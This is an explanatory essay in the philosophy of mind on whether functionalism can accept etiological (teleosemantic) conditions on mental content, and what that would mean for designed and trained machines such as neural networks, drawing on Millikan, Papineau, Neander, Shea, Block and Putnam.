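# Functionalism about mind and artificial systems: do etiological conditions on content limit it?

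## What is functionalism, and what is an etiological condition on content?

Functionalism is the view in the philosophy of mind that a mental state, such as pain, is the kind of state it is because of the role it plays among sensory inputs, behaviour and other mental states. The material that plays the role does not matter. The modern versions date from the 1960s, when Hilary Putnam and others took the digital computer as a model of the mind. Since then, arguments that a machine could think have usually started from functionalism.

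An etiological condition on content is a requirement about causal history. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others hold that a state can be about something, and so be right or wrong about it, only if it has the right kind of history, usually one of natural selection or learning. Functionalism, by contrast, concerns a system's present organisation, so it is not obvious that anyone can hold both views, or what a machine would need in order to think if both were true.

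### Mental states as roles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple account of pain. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state and, if no stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. On this account, anything is in pain whenever it is in an internal state with these causes and effects. The firing of certain nerve fibres may play this role in humans, and something else might play it in a silicon Martian or an android.

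Functionalism differs from behaviourism, the older view that a mental state is just a disposition to behave, because it defines each mental state partly by its relations to others. Someone who believes that it will rain might not take an umbrella if he enjoys getting wet. A belief leads to a particular action only when combined with desires and other beliefs, so functionalists define these states together.

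Machine functionalism, the earliest detailed version of functionalism, identifies mental states with the states in a machine table. For every combination of current state and input, the table lists what a device will do and which state it will enter next. Block (1978) illustrates the idea in *Troubles with Functionalism* with a vending machine that sells a Coke for ten cents.

| Input | In state S1 | In state S2 |
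| --- | --- | --- |
| Nickel | No output; go to S2 | Coke; go to S1 |
| Dime | Coke; stay in S1 | Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

S2 is the state of a machine that already holds a nickel towards the next Coke. The table fully defines S1 and S2, so a device with gears and a device with transistors can both be in S2. Functionalists claim that a vastly larger table describes a human being and that pain is one of the states in that table, though none of them believes that a Coke machine wants anything.

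Each state in such a table is the total state of the system at a moment, while people are in many mental states at once. Most later functionalists therefore prefer causal-role functionalism, which defines each mental state by its place in a psychological theory. The method comes from the philosopher David Lewis. Take a theory T that connects mental states with inputs I and outputs O, replace every mental term with a variable F, and assert that there are states that fit the pattern. If F₁₇ is the variable that replaced the word "pain", then:

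x is in pain if and only if ∃F₁ … ∃Fₙ [T(F₁ … Fₙ, I₁ … Iₖ, O₁ … Oₘ) and x has F₁₇]

Block's toy theory is that skin damage causes pain, that pain causes worry and a cry of "Ouch", and that worry wrinkles the brow. Being in pain is then being in a state that skin damage causes, and that causes both a cry of "Ouch" and a second state, which wrinkles the brow. This definition contains no mental words. Block points out that someone could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a brow and a tape recorder that met the definition but felt nothing. Functionalists are betting that anything meeting the definition from some much richer theory would feel pain.

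In *The nature of mental states*, Putnam (1975) argued for functionalism, which holds that the material does not matter, and against the view that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. That view requires a state that occurs in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile, octopus or any extraterrestrial life there may be, and that could never occur in a creature incapable of pain. The view covers all psychological states, so a single counterexample would refute it. If an octopus and a mammal can both be hungry, and the physical basis of hunger differs between them, hunger is not a type of brain state. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a case exists. He was not certain, because evolution might conceivably arrive at one physical basis for pain everywhere, just as it separately produced physically very similar eyes in octopuses and mammals.

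Multiple realisability is the possibility that physically different systems have the same kind of mental state. Block cautions that differences of material alone prove little, because wood and metal can share a temperature, which is still a physical magnitude. The argument needs the stronger claim that no physical property is common to all and only the things that realise a given table. That claim looks plausible even for the Coke machine.

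If pain and belief do not require neurons, a machine with the right organisation has them too. Functionalists disagree about how much of a brain's organisation the machine would have to share. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, distinguishes mainstream functionalists, who care about the detailed processing between the sensory and the motor neurons, from input-output functionalists, who do not. The two groups would disagree about a robot whose brain is a future GPT-type network that turns the same inputs into the same outputs as some person's brain. Mainstream functionalists would deny, or at least doubt, that the robot has a mind, while input-output functionalists, including Pelczar, would say it has a mind just like that person's.

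Block argues that functionalism as usually stated attributes minds to things that have none, and that any version strict enough to avoid this will deny minds to some creatures that have them. His example of the first problem is a human-looking body with a crowd of little men in its head. Each man carries out one square of an enormous machine table, so that the whole system simulates a real person. Functionalism implies that this system has the person's mental states, which many people find hard to believe. The dispute is about whether the right present organisation is enough for having mental states, and neither of Pelczar's camps asks where that organisation came from.

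### Content and misrepresentation

Pain is a convenient example partly because it lets one ignore content, which is what a belief represents as being the case. The belief that it will rain and the belief that it will snow play similar roles: perception and inference produce them, and they combine with desires to guide action. But they differ in content. Most functional theories treat them as one attitude towards two propositions, which leaves open what makes a given state a belief in one proposition rather than the other.

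A state with content can be wrong. A state can be the belief that today is sunny only if it is false on days that are not sunny. So a theory of content has to allow for misrepresentation, and the most obvious theory does not.

A causal theory of content explains what a mental state represents by what causes it. Frogs flick out their tongues at small, dark, moving things, and flies set off a state in the frog's visual system, so perhaps that state represents flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) defines the "crude causal theory" as the view that a state R represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F is always what causes R. If an experimenter flicks a pellet past the frog, the pellet sets off the same state and the frog flicks out its tongue. The frog seems to have made a mistake, but it can't have made one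 on the crude theory. The state is always caused by the presence of a fly or a pellet, so it represents that a fly or a pellet is present, which is true. Any other cause of a false alarm would become part of the content in the same way. Jerry Fodor, who pressed this objection in the 1980s, called it the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a disjunction, or "either/or".

Replacing "always" with "usually" does not help much. In a laboratory that stocked more pellets than flies, a frog's state would then represent pellets. A hare that bolts at every rustle is wrong most of the time because most rustles are wind, yet by a frequency test its alarm would be about wind. Appealing to information does not help either. In Fred Dretske's strict sense, a state carries the information that there is a fly only when there is a fly, so false information is impossible by definition.

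To handle the frog case, a theory of content needs a standard that picks out some causes of a state as the right ones, even when other causes are common. The standard cannot depend on what anyone means or intends, because the theory would then be explaining content in terms of content. Biology appears to have such a standard, since biologists talk about what an organ is for and about when it fails to do that.

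### Two senses of "function"

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Philosophers have two quite different explanations of why the noise is not part of its function.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, starts from the way scientists explain complicated capacities by breaking them down into simpler ones. An assembly line can make a product because each worker can do one task and the tasks come in the right order. A worker's function is the task we cite in this explanation. In general, a part of a system has the function of doing something, relative to an analysis of one of the system's capacities, if the part can do that thing and the analysis explains the capacity partly by appeal to its doing so. The heart functions as a pump because pumping helps explain how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and waste. The heart's noise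 normally explains nothing of interest, but if some psychological capacity turned out to depend on a regular thump, Cummins would accept that the heart functions as a noise-maker relative to an analysis of that capacity.

Functions of this kind are causal-role functions, and they suit functionalism well. Cummins observes that the more a system's organisation explains its capacities, the less the physical details matter. So a person's capacity to solve a problem and a machine's might have substantially the same explanation.

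Causal-role functions do not, however, supply a standard that a thing can fail to meet. By Cummins's definition, whatever functions as a pump must be capable of pumping. Millikan (*In Defense of Proper Functions*, 1989) objects that a heart too diseased to pump still has pumping as its function, just as a can opener that will not open cans is still a can opener. A thing can also have a causal-role function without being for anything. Clouds, for example, have one in the water cycle because they produce rain. Some defenders of Cummins reply that biology can do without the notion of malfunction, and others that malfunction is only a departure from what is statistically normal. A problem with the statistical reply is that a heart disease would cease to be a malfunction if it spread to most of a population.

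The rival account, the etiological one, defines a thing's function by its history. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there, and later writers tied this idea to selection. For Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, the proper function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection selected it. Ancestral hearts pumped blood and made a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped their owners survive and reproduce, and so helped the genes for hearts to spread. A diseased heart belongs to the same lineage, so it has the same function even though it fails to perform it. Millikan's definition is broader. Roughly, an item has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier items that performed that function and exists partly because they did, or if a device that has the function produced the item as its normal means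 of performing it. This definition covers learned behaviour, words and tools as well as organs.

Cummins had already argued that natural selection cannot explain an organ's presence by what the organ does. Freshwater protozoans have a contractile vacuole, a small sac that expels excess water. Marine protozoans have one too, although their problem is losing water. Each organism has the sac because it inherited a genetic plan for one, and the plan would build the sac whatever the sac did. Selection eliminates bad plans but does not create good ones. The objection has some force against the claim that this particular heart exists because hearts pump, which is close to Millikan's wording. It is much weaker against Neander's version, which needs only an explanation of why certain genotypes did well in the past. Cummins allows that the effects of organs can help to explain that.

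The etiological condition applies this idea to content. A state has content only if the state, or the mechanism that produces or uses it, has a suitable history of selection or learning, and that history settles what the state is supposed to correspond to. ("Supposed to" means only that the thing can malfunction, with no moral implication.) The frog's state is wrong about the pellet because ancestral frogs got food by snapping at flies, and pellets aren't food. Theories that ground content in functions are called teleosemantic, and they differ over whether the frog's state represents a fly, food or a small dark moving thing. If it represents a small dark moving thing, the frog's state isn't wrong about the pellet. The theories also differ over which histories count. Natural selection is the standard case, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists proposals that admit conditioning,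 other forms of learning, and the retention of some neural structures at the expense of others.

### Programmed and trained machines

Some artificial systems follow rules that programmers wrote. The software in a vending machine may contain something like the Coke table line by line, and the medical expert systems of the 1970s consisted largely of if-then rules that engineers worked out with doctors. If a variable in such a program stands for a patient's temperature, the obvious explanation is that a programmer meant it to.

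Neural networks, including today's language models, get their detailed behaviour from training. Engineers choose how the units are connected, but training sets the strength, or weight, of each connection. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's output is from a target, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. This cycle repeats many times. In pretraining, a language model's target is the next piece of text in a huge collection. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further, sometimes using examples of good answers and sometimes using reinforcement learning, in which a person or program scores the model's own answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

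Suppose a machine of either sort shared a person's present organisation in every respect that matters to a functionalist. It would still lack the person's ancestry and upbringing. Functionalists have long accepted that having the same functional organisation does not guarantee having all the same mental states. Block remarks that a newly made, cell-for-cell duplicate of someone who remembers being bar-mitzvahed would not remember it, because it never happened to the duplicate. He therefore limits functionalism to states that depend only on what is inside the person. Functionalists can easily accept this limit for memory, since everyone agrees that remembering an event requires the event to have happened. The etiological condition could exclude far more. On a strict reading, the duplicate would have no beliefs about bar mitzvahs or rain, not even false ones. Neither would the machine, unless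 its design or training can count as a history of the right kind.

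## How can a history of selection fix what a state represents?

A theory of content has to explain what makes a state a representation and why it represents one thing and not another. Millikan (1991), in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, argues that it isn't enough to describe how a thinker's present states relate to the world when they are true, because a state that lacks that relation might be a false representation or not a representation at all. Teleosemantic theories use functions to distinguish these cases. A false belief is supposed to correspond to how things are and fails to, while a stone's temperature, for example, isn't supposed to correspond to anything.

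Ruth Millikan, David Papineau, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea have developed some of the most discussed versions. All explain "supposed to" mainly by history, but they disagree about which part of the history fixes the content and what kinds of history can do so.

### Producers and consumers

In Millikan's theory, every representation has a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it. Natural selection or individual learning has fitted the two to work together. They can be separate animals. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, it is the producer, and the nearby beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. A frog's visual system produces a signal, and the motor mechanisms that shoot out the tongue consume it.

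According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a signal's content depends on the past occasions when the consumer's response had the benefit that explains why consumers of that kind survived. The signal represents whatever it had to correspond to on those occasions for the response to work in the way it did. Diving in response to a splash saved beavers when danger was nearby and wasted energy when there was none, so a splash at a given place and time represents danger there and then.

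Millikan calls this correspondence a mapping rule, because it covers a family of signals. Any splash represents danger at the time and place of that splash. The honeybee's waggle dance has a richer rule, in which the direction and length of the dancer's run correspond to the direction and distance of nectar, and the watching bees fly accordingly. The rule gives a content to every possible dance, including those no bee has yet performed.

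In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) illustrates the same structure with the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. Each call represents the circumstance in which the response to it would help the monkeys survive. Looking up helps against eagles, so the call that prompts it means "eagle". It would still mean "eagle" if callers often gave it when they saw fast-moving clouds or low aeroplanes.

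In Papineau's general scheme, a consumer responds to a representation R with behaviour B, and the consumer's function is to achieve an end E. R then represents C, the condition that ensures that B brings about E. For the eagle call, B is looking up, E is survival, and C is the presence of an eagle.

The scheme doesn't mention what causes R, so it avoids the disjunction problem in its original form. A theory that starts from the causes of the call needs a reason to exclude clouds. Papineau's theory already excludes them, because looking up does a monkey no good when there is only a cloud. The scheme also avoids a regress. If a call had meaning only because the hearers formed a thought with that meaning, the thought's meaning would need explaining too. Here the hearers interpret the call just by acting in a way that is appropriate when an eagle is present. The same explanation applies to a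 brain state that a monkey's visual system produces and its motor system consumes.

Critics object that a false representation can perform its biological function perfectly well, because evolution selects for reproduction and not truth. For example, selection could easily favour monkeys whose eagle calls are mostly false alarms (Papineau does not claim that real vervets are like this), since a needless glance does little harm and missing an eagle may be fatal. Papineau replies that only the true calls benefited the monkeys, and that this benefit outweighed the harm done by the false alarms. Fertilisation is likewise the function of sperm, even though nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg. Similarly, the alarm of a hare that bolts at every rustle is about predators, however often the wind sets it off.

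### Desires and beliefs

A human belief, unlike a vervet's call, isn't tied to a single response. Someone who believes there is food in the fridge might open it, lock it or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. For creatures with beliefs and desires, Papineau therefore explains desires first. The content of a desire is the effect it is supposed to produce, meaning the effect that led natural selection or learning from reward to favour the capacity to form that desire. The content of a belief is then the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires it combines with. Suppose a belief leads a hungry person to go to the fridge. If food in the fridge is what guarantees that he will get to eat, then the belief is that there is food in the fridge.

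Papineau uses Neander's idea of a specific function to explain why the desire is for food and not for survival, which is what food is ultimately good for. The heart is supposed to pump blood, and by doing so to circulate oxygen and keep the animal alive. But if oxygen fails to circulate, the heart may be pumping well and the lungs may be at fault. Only pumping is specific to the heart. Likewise, a desire for water has done its job once water is in the body, even if the stomach then fails to absorb it.

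The idea also deals with lucky successes. A thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and comes across a pool on the way. Its false belief that there is water in the stream has led it to a drink. Papineau replies that the belief's specific function was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. There was no water there, so the belief did not perform its function.

A harder case is a belief that benefits its holder because it is false. Most psychologically healthy people seem to overrate their own social standing, and perhaps selection favoured this because it makes them more enterprising. Papineau allows that such a belief has two functions, just as large earlobes may help with both hearing and heat loss, but holds that only the function of guiding action towards what the person wants fixes the content. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100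 because he thinks he is popular will get the money only if he is right. This reply needs a reason for singling out that function, and a fairly good one is that all beliefs guide action, while few have the other use.

The definition of belief content has more serious problems. Nobody acts on a single belief. Going to the fridge, for example, also depends on beliefs about where the fridge is and whether one can walk. Papineau therefore assigns conditions of success to whole sets of beliefs, and works out each belief's content by comparing the sets that contain it. But even a complete set of true beliefs doesn't guarantee success, because success also depends on things like gravity and oxygen concentration, about which most people have no beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the account needs further changes and that it is unclear what they should be.

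### Neander's response functions

Neander starts from what causes a representation, whereas Millikan and Papineau start from what happens after it occurs. She argues that a sensory system can have the function of responding to something, which means that the thing causes the system to go into a certain state. If selection favoured a visual system partly because red things put it into a state R, then R represents that something red is present.

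This needs a further clause, because red things affect the brain only by way of light and the retina. Selection favoured responding to the pattern on the retina too, yet people see tomatoes and not retinal patterns. So Neander's definition has two parts. R represents C if:

1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
2. where selection also favoured producing R in response to something nearer in the causal chain, it did so because this was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

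Neander (2017), in *A Mark of the Mental*, offers this account only for sensory and perceptual representations. That restriction protects it from some obvious counterexamples. For example, tomorrow doesn't cause thoughts about tomorrow, but the account doesn't cover those thoughts because they aren't perceptions. A large extension of her theory, or a different theory, therefore has to cover most of what people think about.

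Neander's main argument for the theory comes from scientific practice. According to *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, a review of her book, she starts from the claim that mainstream cognitive science already attributes to parts of the brain the function of carrying and using information. Information is about something, and a thing with a function can malfunction, so the states of a system with this function can be about something and misrepresent it.

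The clause about means may be the weak point. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, doubt that it keeps retinal patterns out of the content, and they count it as an advantage of Millikan's approach that the problem doesn't arise. On that approach, content depends on what the frog's response needed in order to succeed in feeding it. Light on the retina doesn't feed the frog, so it isn't a candidate.

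### Shea's stabilised outcomes

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, sets aside conscious states, beliefs and desires, and concentrates on the simpler representations that psychologists and neuroscientists study. He doesn't require a separate producer and consumer, which helps with brains whose parts are too interconnected to divide that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory depends on how a system brings about outcomes, such as a movement or its result.

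The outcome has to be robust, so that the system produces it in response to different inputs and under different conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this test. One that also closes them when the light changes just passes it. Some process must also have stabilised the outcome, which means that the system produces it now partly because of the good it did before. Shea names three such processes:

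- natural selection, in which an outcome spreads because it helped ancestors to reproduce;
- the persistence of an organism, in which an outcome helped this very individual to stay alive;
- learning with feedback, in which the results of behaviour make that behaviour more or less likely.

Finally, the system must bring the outcome about by using parts of itself that stand in some useful relation to the world. The relation can be a correlation, as when a cell tends to be active when food is present, or a similarity of structure, as between a map and the area it shows. Shea's main example of structural similarity is the cognitive map in the rat's hippocampus, a brain area involved in navigation.

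Tyler Burge objects that teleosemantic theories imply that representations are nearly everywhere. Millikan's arguably implies that all living things have them, and Shea's that many plants and bacteria do. Burge thinks that ascribing representations to a bacterium adds nothing to what biology already explains without them. Some defenders reply by adding requirements. Peter Schulte, for instance, proposes that a sensory system represents only if it can register the same size, colour or shape under varying conditions. Others accept that bacteria have representations. A theorist who accepts this can hardly exclude a computer for being too simple, and would have to exclude it because of its history instead.

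### What does the frog's state represent?

A frog snaps at anything suitably small, dark and moving, and enough of those things are flies to keep it fed. Jerry Fodor asked how a history of selection could make the frog's state represent flies rather than small, dark, moving things. Suppose that around some pond the flies are exactly the small, dark, moving things. The same frogs then survive whether we describe them as snapping at flies or at small, dark, moving things. If the content depends on which description a biologist chooses, selection hasn't fixed it.

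A similar problem arises without the artificial supposition about the pond, because selection favours a trait for a whole chain of effects. Neander imagines antelopes whose altered haemoglobin takes up more oxygen. This lets them live on higher ground, where they find richer pasture and become healthier and more fertile. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects. In the same way, the frog's detector responds to a small, dark, moving thing, which leads the frog to catch it, swallow it, digest it and perhaps leave more offspring. The history of selection includes every link in this chain, so a theory of content needs a principle for picking the link that fixes what the detector's state represents.

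| Theory | What the frog's state represents | Is the frog wrong about a pellet? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Papineau (2016) | A flying insect | Yes |
| Neander | A small, dark, moving thing | No |

Millikan holds that the frog's state represents "frog food" because the function of the tongue-snapping mechanism is to feed the frog, which requires that the frog snap at food. Whether the food is a fly makes no difference. Critics object that the frog's success also depended on other conditions, such as the fly being free of infection and no hungry crow standing by. Yet it is absurd to say that the frog's state represents "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the state could have this content only if the frog's visual system had the function of detecting such things, and nothing that reaches the frog's eye carries information about infections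 or crows. This reply is awkward for her because the frog's eye detects food only in the sense that small, dark, moving things are usually food, and presumably they are usually uninfected too.

Papineau uses specific functions to argue that the frog's state represents a flying insect. If the frog catches a fly and can't swallow it, the prey-catching system isn't at fault, so that system's specific job is to catch flies. The signal belongs to that system and not to the larger system that also swallows and digests. Papineau once held that the content of the frog's state was indeterminate, but he changed his mind when he saw how to apply specific functions to it. His argument needs two principles, however. He rules out small, dark, moving things because catching a speck of dirt doesn't benefit the frog, and he rules out food because digestion is another system's job. A critic could ask why the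 prey-catching system's specific job isn't just to catch small, dark, moving things, since the system isn't obviously at fault if the thing it catches is dirt.

Neander denies that the frog's visual state represents nutritional value, because selection can favour a system for a sensitivity only if ancestral systems had that sensitivity, and no frog's visual system has ever been sensitive to nutritional value as such. On her view, a frog can still be wrong about what it sees. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a relay station in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, and its visual system is not supposed to respond to such things in this way. But a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet makes no mistake about what it sees. Papineau thinks Neander reaches this conclusion because she wrongly assumes that a trait in a healthy animal can't malfunction merely because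 its surroundings are unhelpful.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows how theories that appeal to selection can disagree about what a state represents. The kimu are simple creatures whose only predators, the snorf, hunt them at dawn in the valley. A mutation makes some kimu respond to red and approach it. They climb the hills each morning towards the red sunrise, the snorf can't follow, and the mutation spreads. According to Millikan's theory, the new state represents the absence of snorf, because that is what made climbing worthwhile. Pietroski finds this incredible, because the kimu would walk up to a red flag planted in a crowd of snorf. On Neander's theory, the state represents red. Papineau replies that it depends on what else the kimu can do with the state. If they used their colour vision for many purposes, such as finding apples, then redness would be what all those uses had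 in common. If the state only sends them up a hill away from predators, "no snorf here" is a reasonable reading.

Some philosophers try to avoid choosing between useful properties and detectable ones. Martínez (2010), in *A Naturalistic Account of Content and an Application to Modal Epistemology*, argues that theories that start from useful properties end up with contents that are too elaborate, such as "fertile mate that will not die before reproducing", while theories that start from detectable properties end up with contents too close to the sense organs. He proposes that simple representations exploit clusters of properties that regularly occur together because something in nature keeps them together. Flies, for example, are small, dark, moving and nutritious. On this view, the frog's state represents the kind of thing that has all these properties, which is roughly a fly. Marc Artiga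 combines this idea with Millikan's theory in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*. One of his cases is a set of dragonfly neurons that fire only when a target of a certain size moves in a certain direction. When they fire, the dragonfly swerves to intercept the target, and it catches its prey about 95 per cent of the time. Any theory that can't determine what the frog's state represents will have the same trouble with these neurons.

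Another response is to accept the indeterminacy, which Daniel Dennett doesn't see as a problem. Karl Bergman compares it to ordinary vagueness and argues that there are good reasons to think it doesn't spread to human beliefs. Accepting some indeterminacy seems right for frogs, which have no general system for making decisions. One visual channel guides a frog's snapping and another guides it around obstacles, and brain damage can disrupt one ability without the other. It would not be surprising if nothing in a frog settled whether it represents flies or food.

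The indeterminacy objection weakens the etiological condition less than it weakens any single theory of content. On all three theories in the table, a brain-damaged frog that snaps at its own leg has got something wrong, and its history is the reason. The theories differ on how much else counts as a mistake, partly because they differ on what ascriptions of content are for. Neander wants contents that fit the way scientists explain vision, in which the brain registers an object's surface features before anything else about it. Papineau and Millikan want contents that explain why the animal's behaviour succeeds when it does.

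### Thoughts that selection never favoured

No genes spread because they made people believe that the Mets will win the World Series. Most human thoughts likewise have no selection history of their own, so teleosemantics has to explain how a history of selection can still determine their content.

Millikan uses derived functions to explain how a history of selection can give content to a state that has never occurred before. A chameleon's camouflage mechanism has the function of matching the animal's skin to whatever is behind it. When the chameleon sits on a brown branch and turns brown, the brown has the derived function of matching that branch, even if no chameleon has ever been that shade before. A bee's dance can likewise point to a patch of nectar that no dance has pointed to before, because selection favoured the whole system of dancing and following. Papineau extends this to sentences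 and thoughts. He doubts that anybody had thought that old tables make good toothpicks until he wrote it down. The thought still has content, because it comes from a system whose function is to build complex thoughts out of simpler concepts.

That leaves the concepts of a table and a toothpick, which people must have learned. Garson and Papineau show how learning could produce a new function, and so a new content, with the example of a very simple rat. The rat enters a new environment where red things are edible and blue things aren't. Red things activate one of its neurons and blue things activate another, and both neurons connect to a third that makes the rat eat. The rat gets food when it tries red things but not when it tries blue ones, so the connection from the "red" neuron survives and the one from the "blue" neuron disappears. The surviving connection now has the function of causing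 the rat to eat, because that effect explains why it survived when the other did not. It can have this function even if the rat's ancestors never encountered red food. Its activity represents that something edible is present, on Millikan's view, or that something red is present, on Neander's.

Real brains seem to do something similar. The chemical dopamine appears to signal unexpected rewards, and one plausible hypothesis is that its release strengthens only the connections that were active in the rewarded behaviour.

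Some learning doesn't fit this pattern. A dog that repeatedly hears a bell before its food arrives comes to expect food when the bell rings, because neurons that fire together become connected. The new connection wasn't selected for a useful effect. Garson and Papineau treat this as a case of derived function. On their view, evolution produced a mechanism whose job is to form connections that match the regularities the animal meets, and the new connection matches the regularity that food follows the bell.

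Martínez agrees that unselected states get their content from selected mechanisms, but doubts that the states have functions of their own. When a dance sends bees to a place with no nectar, the mechanism that produced the dance has failed. It is odd to add that the dance itself should have done otherwise. He thinks the mechanism's function is enough to give the dance its content. This disagreement makes little difference for machines, because on either view a new state can have content only if a mechanism with a function produced it, directly or indirectly.

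It is much less clear that these resources can explain the concept of a quark. Quarks are everywhere, so no animal or learner ever did better than its rivals by responding to them. For some simpler concepts, Millikan suggests that evolution gave us mechanisms for recognising things of a general type, such as faces, and that such a mechanism acquires the more specific purpose of recognising a particular person's face. Nobody has convincingly extended this to the concepts of democracy or a carburettor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this difficulty the most serious objection to teleosemantics, but adds that rival naturalistic theories have not explained such concepts either.

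### Does the history have to be biological?

The four theories give different answers, and a machine's prospects depend on which is right.

Neander's definition of a function comes closest to requiring biology, because it depends on the natural selection of genotypes. A computer has no genotype, so none of its parts would have functions of this kind. But she offered that definition for physiology, and her theory of content doesn't obviously need it. Garson and Papineau use her method to assign content to the rat's new connection, which got its function through learning.

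Millikan's broader definition refers to copying and production but not genes, and she applies it to customs and artefacts as well as organs. So the definition doesn't exclude machines as such, although a machine might get its functions only from its makers' purposes.

Papineau would regard that as a second-class kind of content. He distinguishes original representation, which a state has in its own right, from the derived representation of codes and computer languages, which conscious designers built to serve their purposes. Original representation, he holds, needs natural selection as a "blind" designer, because a designer with thoughts would already have content, and the theory is trying to explain where content comes from. He counts learning by trial and error as selection of the relevant sort, and also the passing of useful habits from parents to children. A machine that owed everything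 to its programmers would have only derived content. One that had learned for itself might be different. (Fred Dretske made learning central to his own theory, with designed machines partly in mind.)

Shea's account is the most permissive. Two of his three stabilising processes involve living things, but the third, learning with feedback, need not, at least as he describes it. He also allows that representational systems may get their functions from design, without any history of stabilisation.

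Anyone who counts learning as selection then has to decide whether selection requires copying, because genes copy themselves but connections between neurons only last or disappear. Justine Kingsbury argues that survival alone can't create a function, since hard rocks on a beach wear away more slowly than soft ones and nobody thinks that hardness is a function of the rocks. Garson and Papineau reply that the rocks don't compete, because how fast one erodes doesn't affect the others, whereas one neural connection can displace another. They add that selection among connections can build on its own results, as natural selection does, because a winning nerve fibre may grow new branches that compete in turn. The weights of an artificial network don't copy themselves either, so a defender of machine content would probably need a similar argument. If selection did require copying, much of what people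 learn would also have to get its functions from some other source, such as the evolved mechanisms of learning.

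## Can a functionalist accept a condition about history?

On etiological theories, what a state represents depends partly on the past, whereas on functionalism as philosophers usually state it, mental states depend on what is going on now. Whether the two conflict depends on what counts as part of a state's functional role, and on whether a belief could have a different content and still be the same belief.

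### Four claims that cannot all be true

Each of these claims is plausible on its own:

1. Playing the right role is enough for being in a given mental state.
2. A state's role consists only of its present causal relations to inputs, outputs and other states.
3. A belief has its content essentially. Nothing could be the belief that there is water in a bottle, for example, unless it was about water.
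4. Two systems that are alike in their present causal relations can differ in content because their histories differ.

Together, the first two claims are ordinary functionalism, as in the simple account of pain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The third claim is natural for beliefs, since a belief about something else would be true in different circumstances. The fourth follows from the etiological condition, but many philosophers with no interest in natural selection accept something like it because of one of Putnam's thought experiments.

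Twin Earth is an imaginary planet where the liquid in the rivers and taps looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure, XYZ. It seems that people there mean XYZ when they say "water", even if they have never noticed anything that would distinguish it from H2O. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, imagines a tour bus carrying people from both planets, who don't differ in any relevant way in their genes or in the stimulation that has reached their bodies. Suppose that the bus has just arrived on Earth, that Ann comes from Earth and Bea from Twin Earth, and that their brains have exactly the same organisation. (Ignore the fact that brains contain water.) They look at the same bottle of water, and each has a thought that she would express by saying "There's water in that bottle". Then:

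- The same bottle caused both thoughts, and the thoughts will have the same effects on what Ann and Bea go on to think and do. If a role consists only of present causal relations, the two thoughts have the same role.
- If playing the role is enough, Bea is in the same mental state as Ann, which is the belief that there is water in the bottle.
- If a belief has its content essentially, Bea's thought is about water.
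- But Bea learned the word "water" from XYZ. If history can make this kind of difference to content, her thought is about XYZ, and it is false.

So Bea's thought both is and isn't about water. The same argument can be made about Swampman, an imagined accidental duplicate of a person, whom philosophers discuss more often. The difference is that on etiological theories Swampman's thought isn't about anything. The bus example is less extreme, because nobody doubts that Bea has thoughts.

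A functionalist has to give up at least one of the four claims. Giving up the fourth means rejecting the etiological condition and finding something in the present that fixes content. The functionalist then has to say that Bea's thoughts switched from XYZ to water when the bus arrived, that they were never about one rather than the other, or that some present fact still connects them with XYZ. A functionalist who keeps the etiological condition has to give up one of the other three claims.

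### Material and history

The best-known argument for functionalism gives no reason to reject a condition on history. Putnam argued that an octopus and a mammal could both be hungry although their brains differ physically. But octopuses and mammals both evolved, and both learn, so their shared hunger might consist either in what their states now do or in what selection favoured those states for doing. The example shows at most that the material doesn't matter. Testing whether history matters requires a case where the organisation is present and the history is missing.

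In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, Papineau discusses a case invented by David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson. Neuroscientists of the future use silicon implants to replace damaged brain parts in people who can no longer form certain beliefs. Papineau points out that a designed implant has a selectional history of a sort, because it results from a technician's beliefs and desires, which have selectional histories themselves. One night, however, a replica of the implant forms in the laboratory by chance, and a surgeon uses it by mistake. The two implants contain the same silicon in the same arrangement, but only the designed one has any selectional history.

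| | With a suitable history | Without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | An ordinary person | An accidental duplicate of a person |
| Silicon | Perhaps a designed implant | The implant that formed by a fluke |

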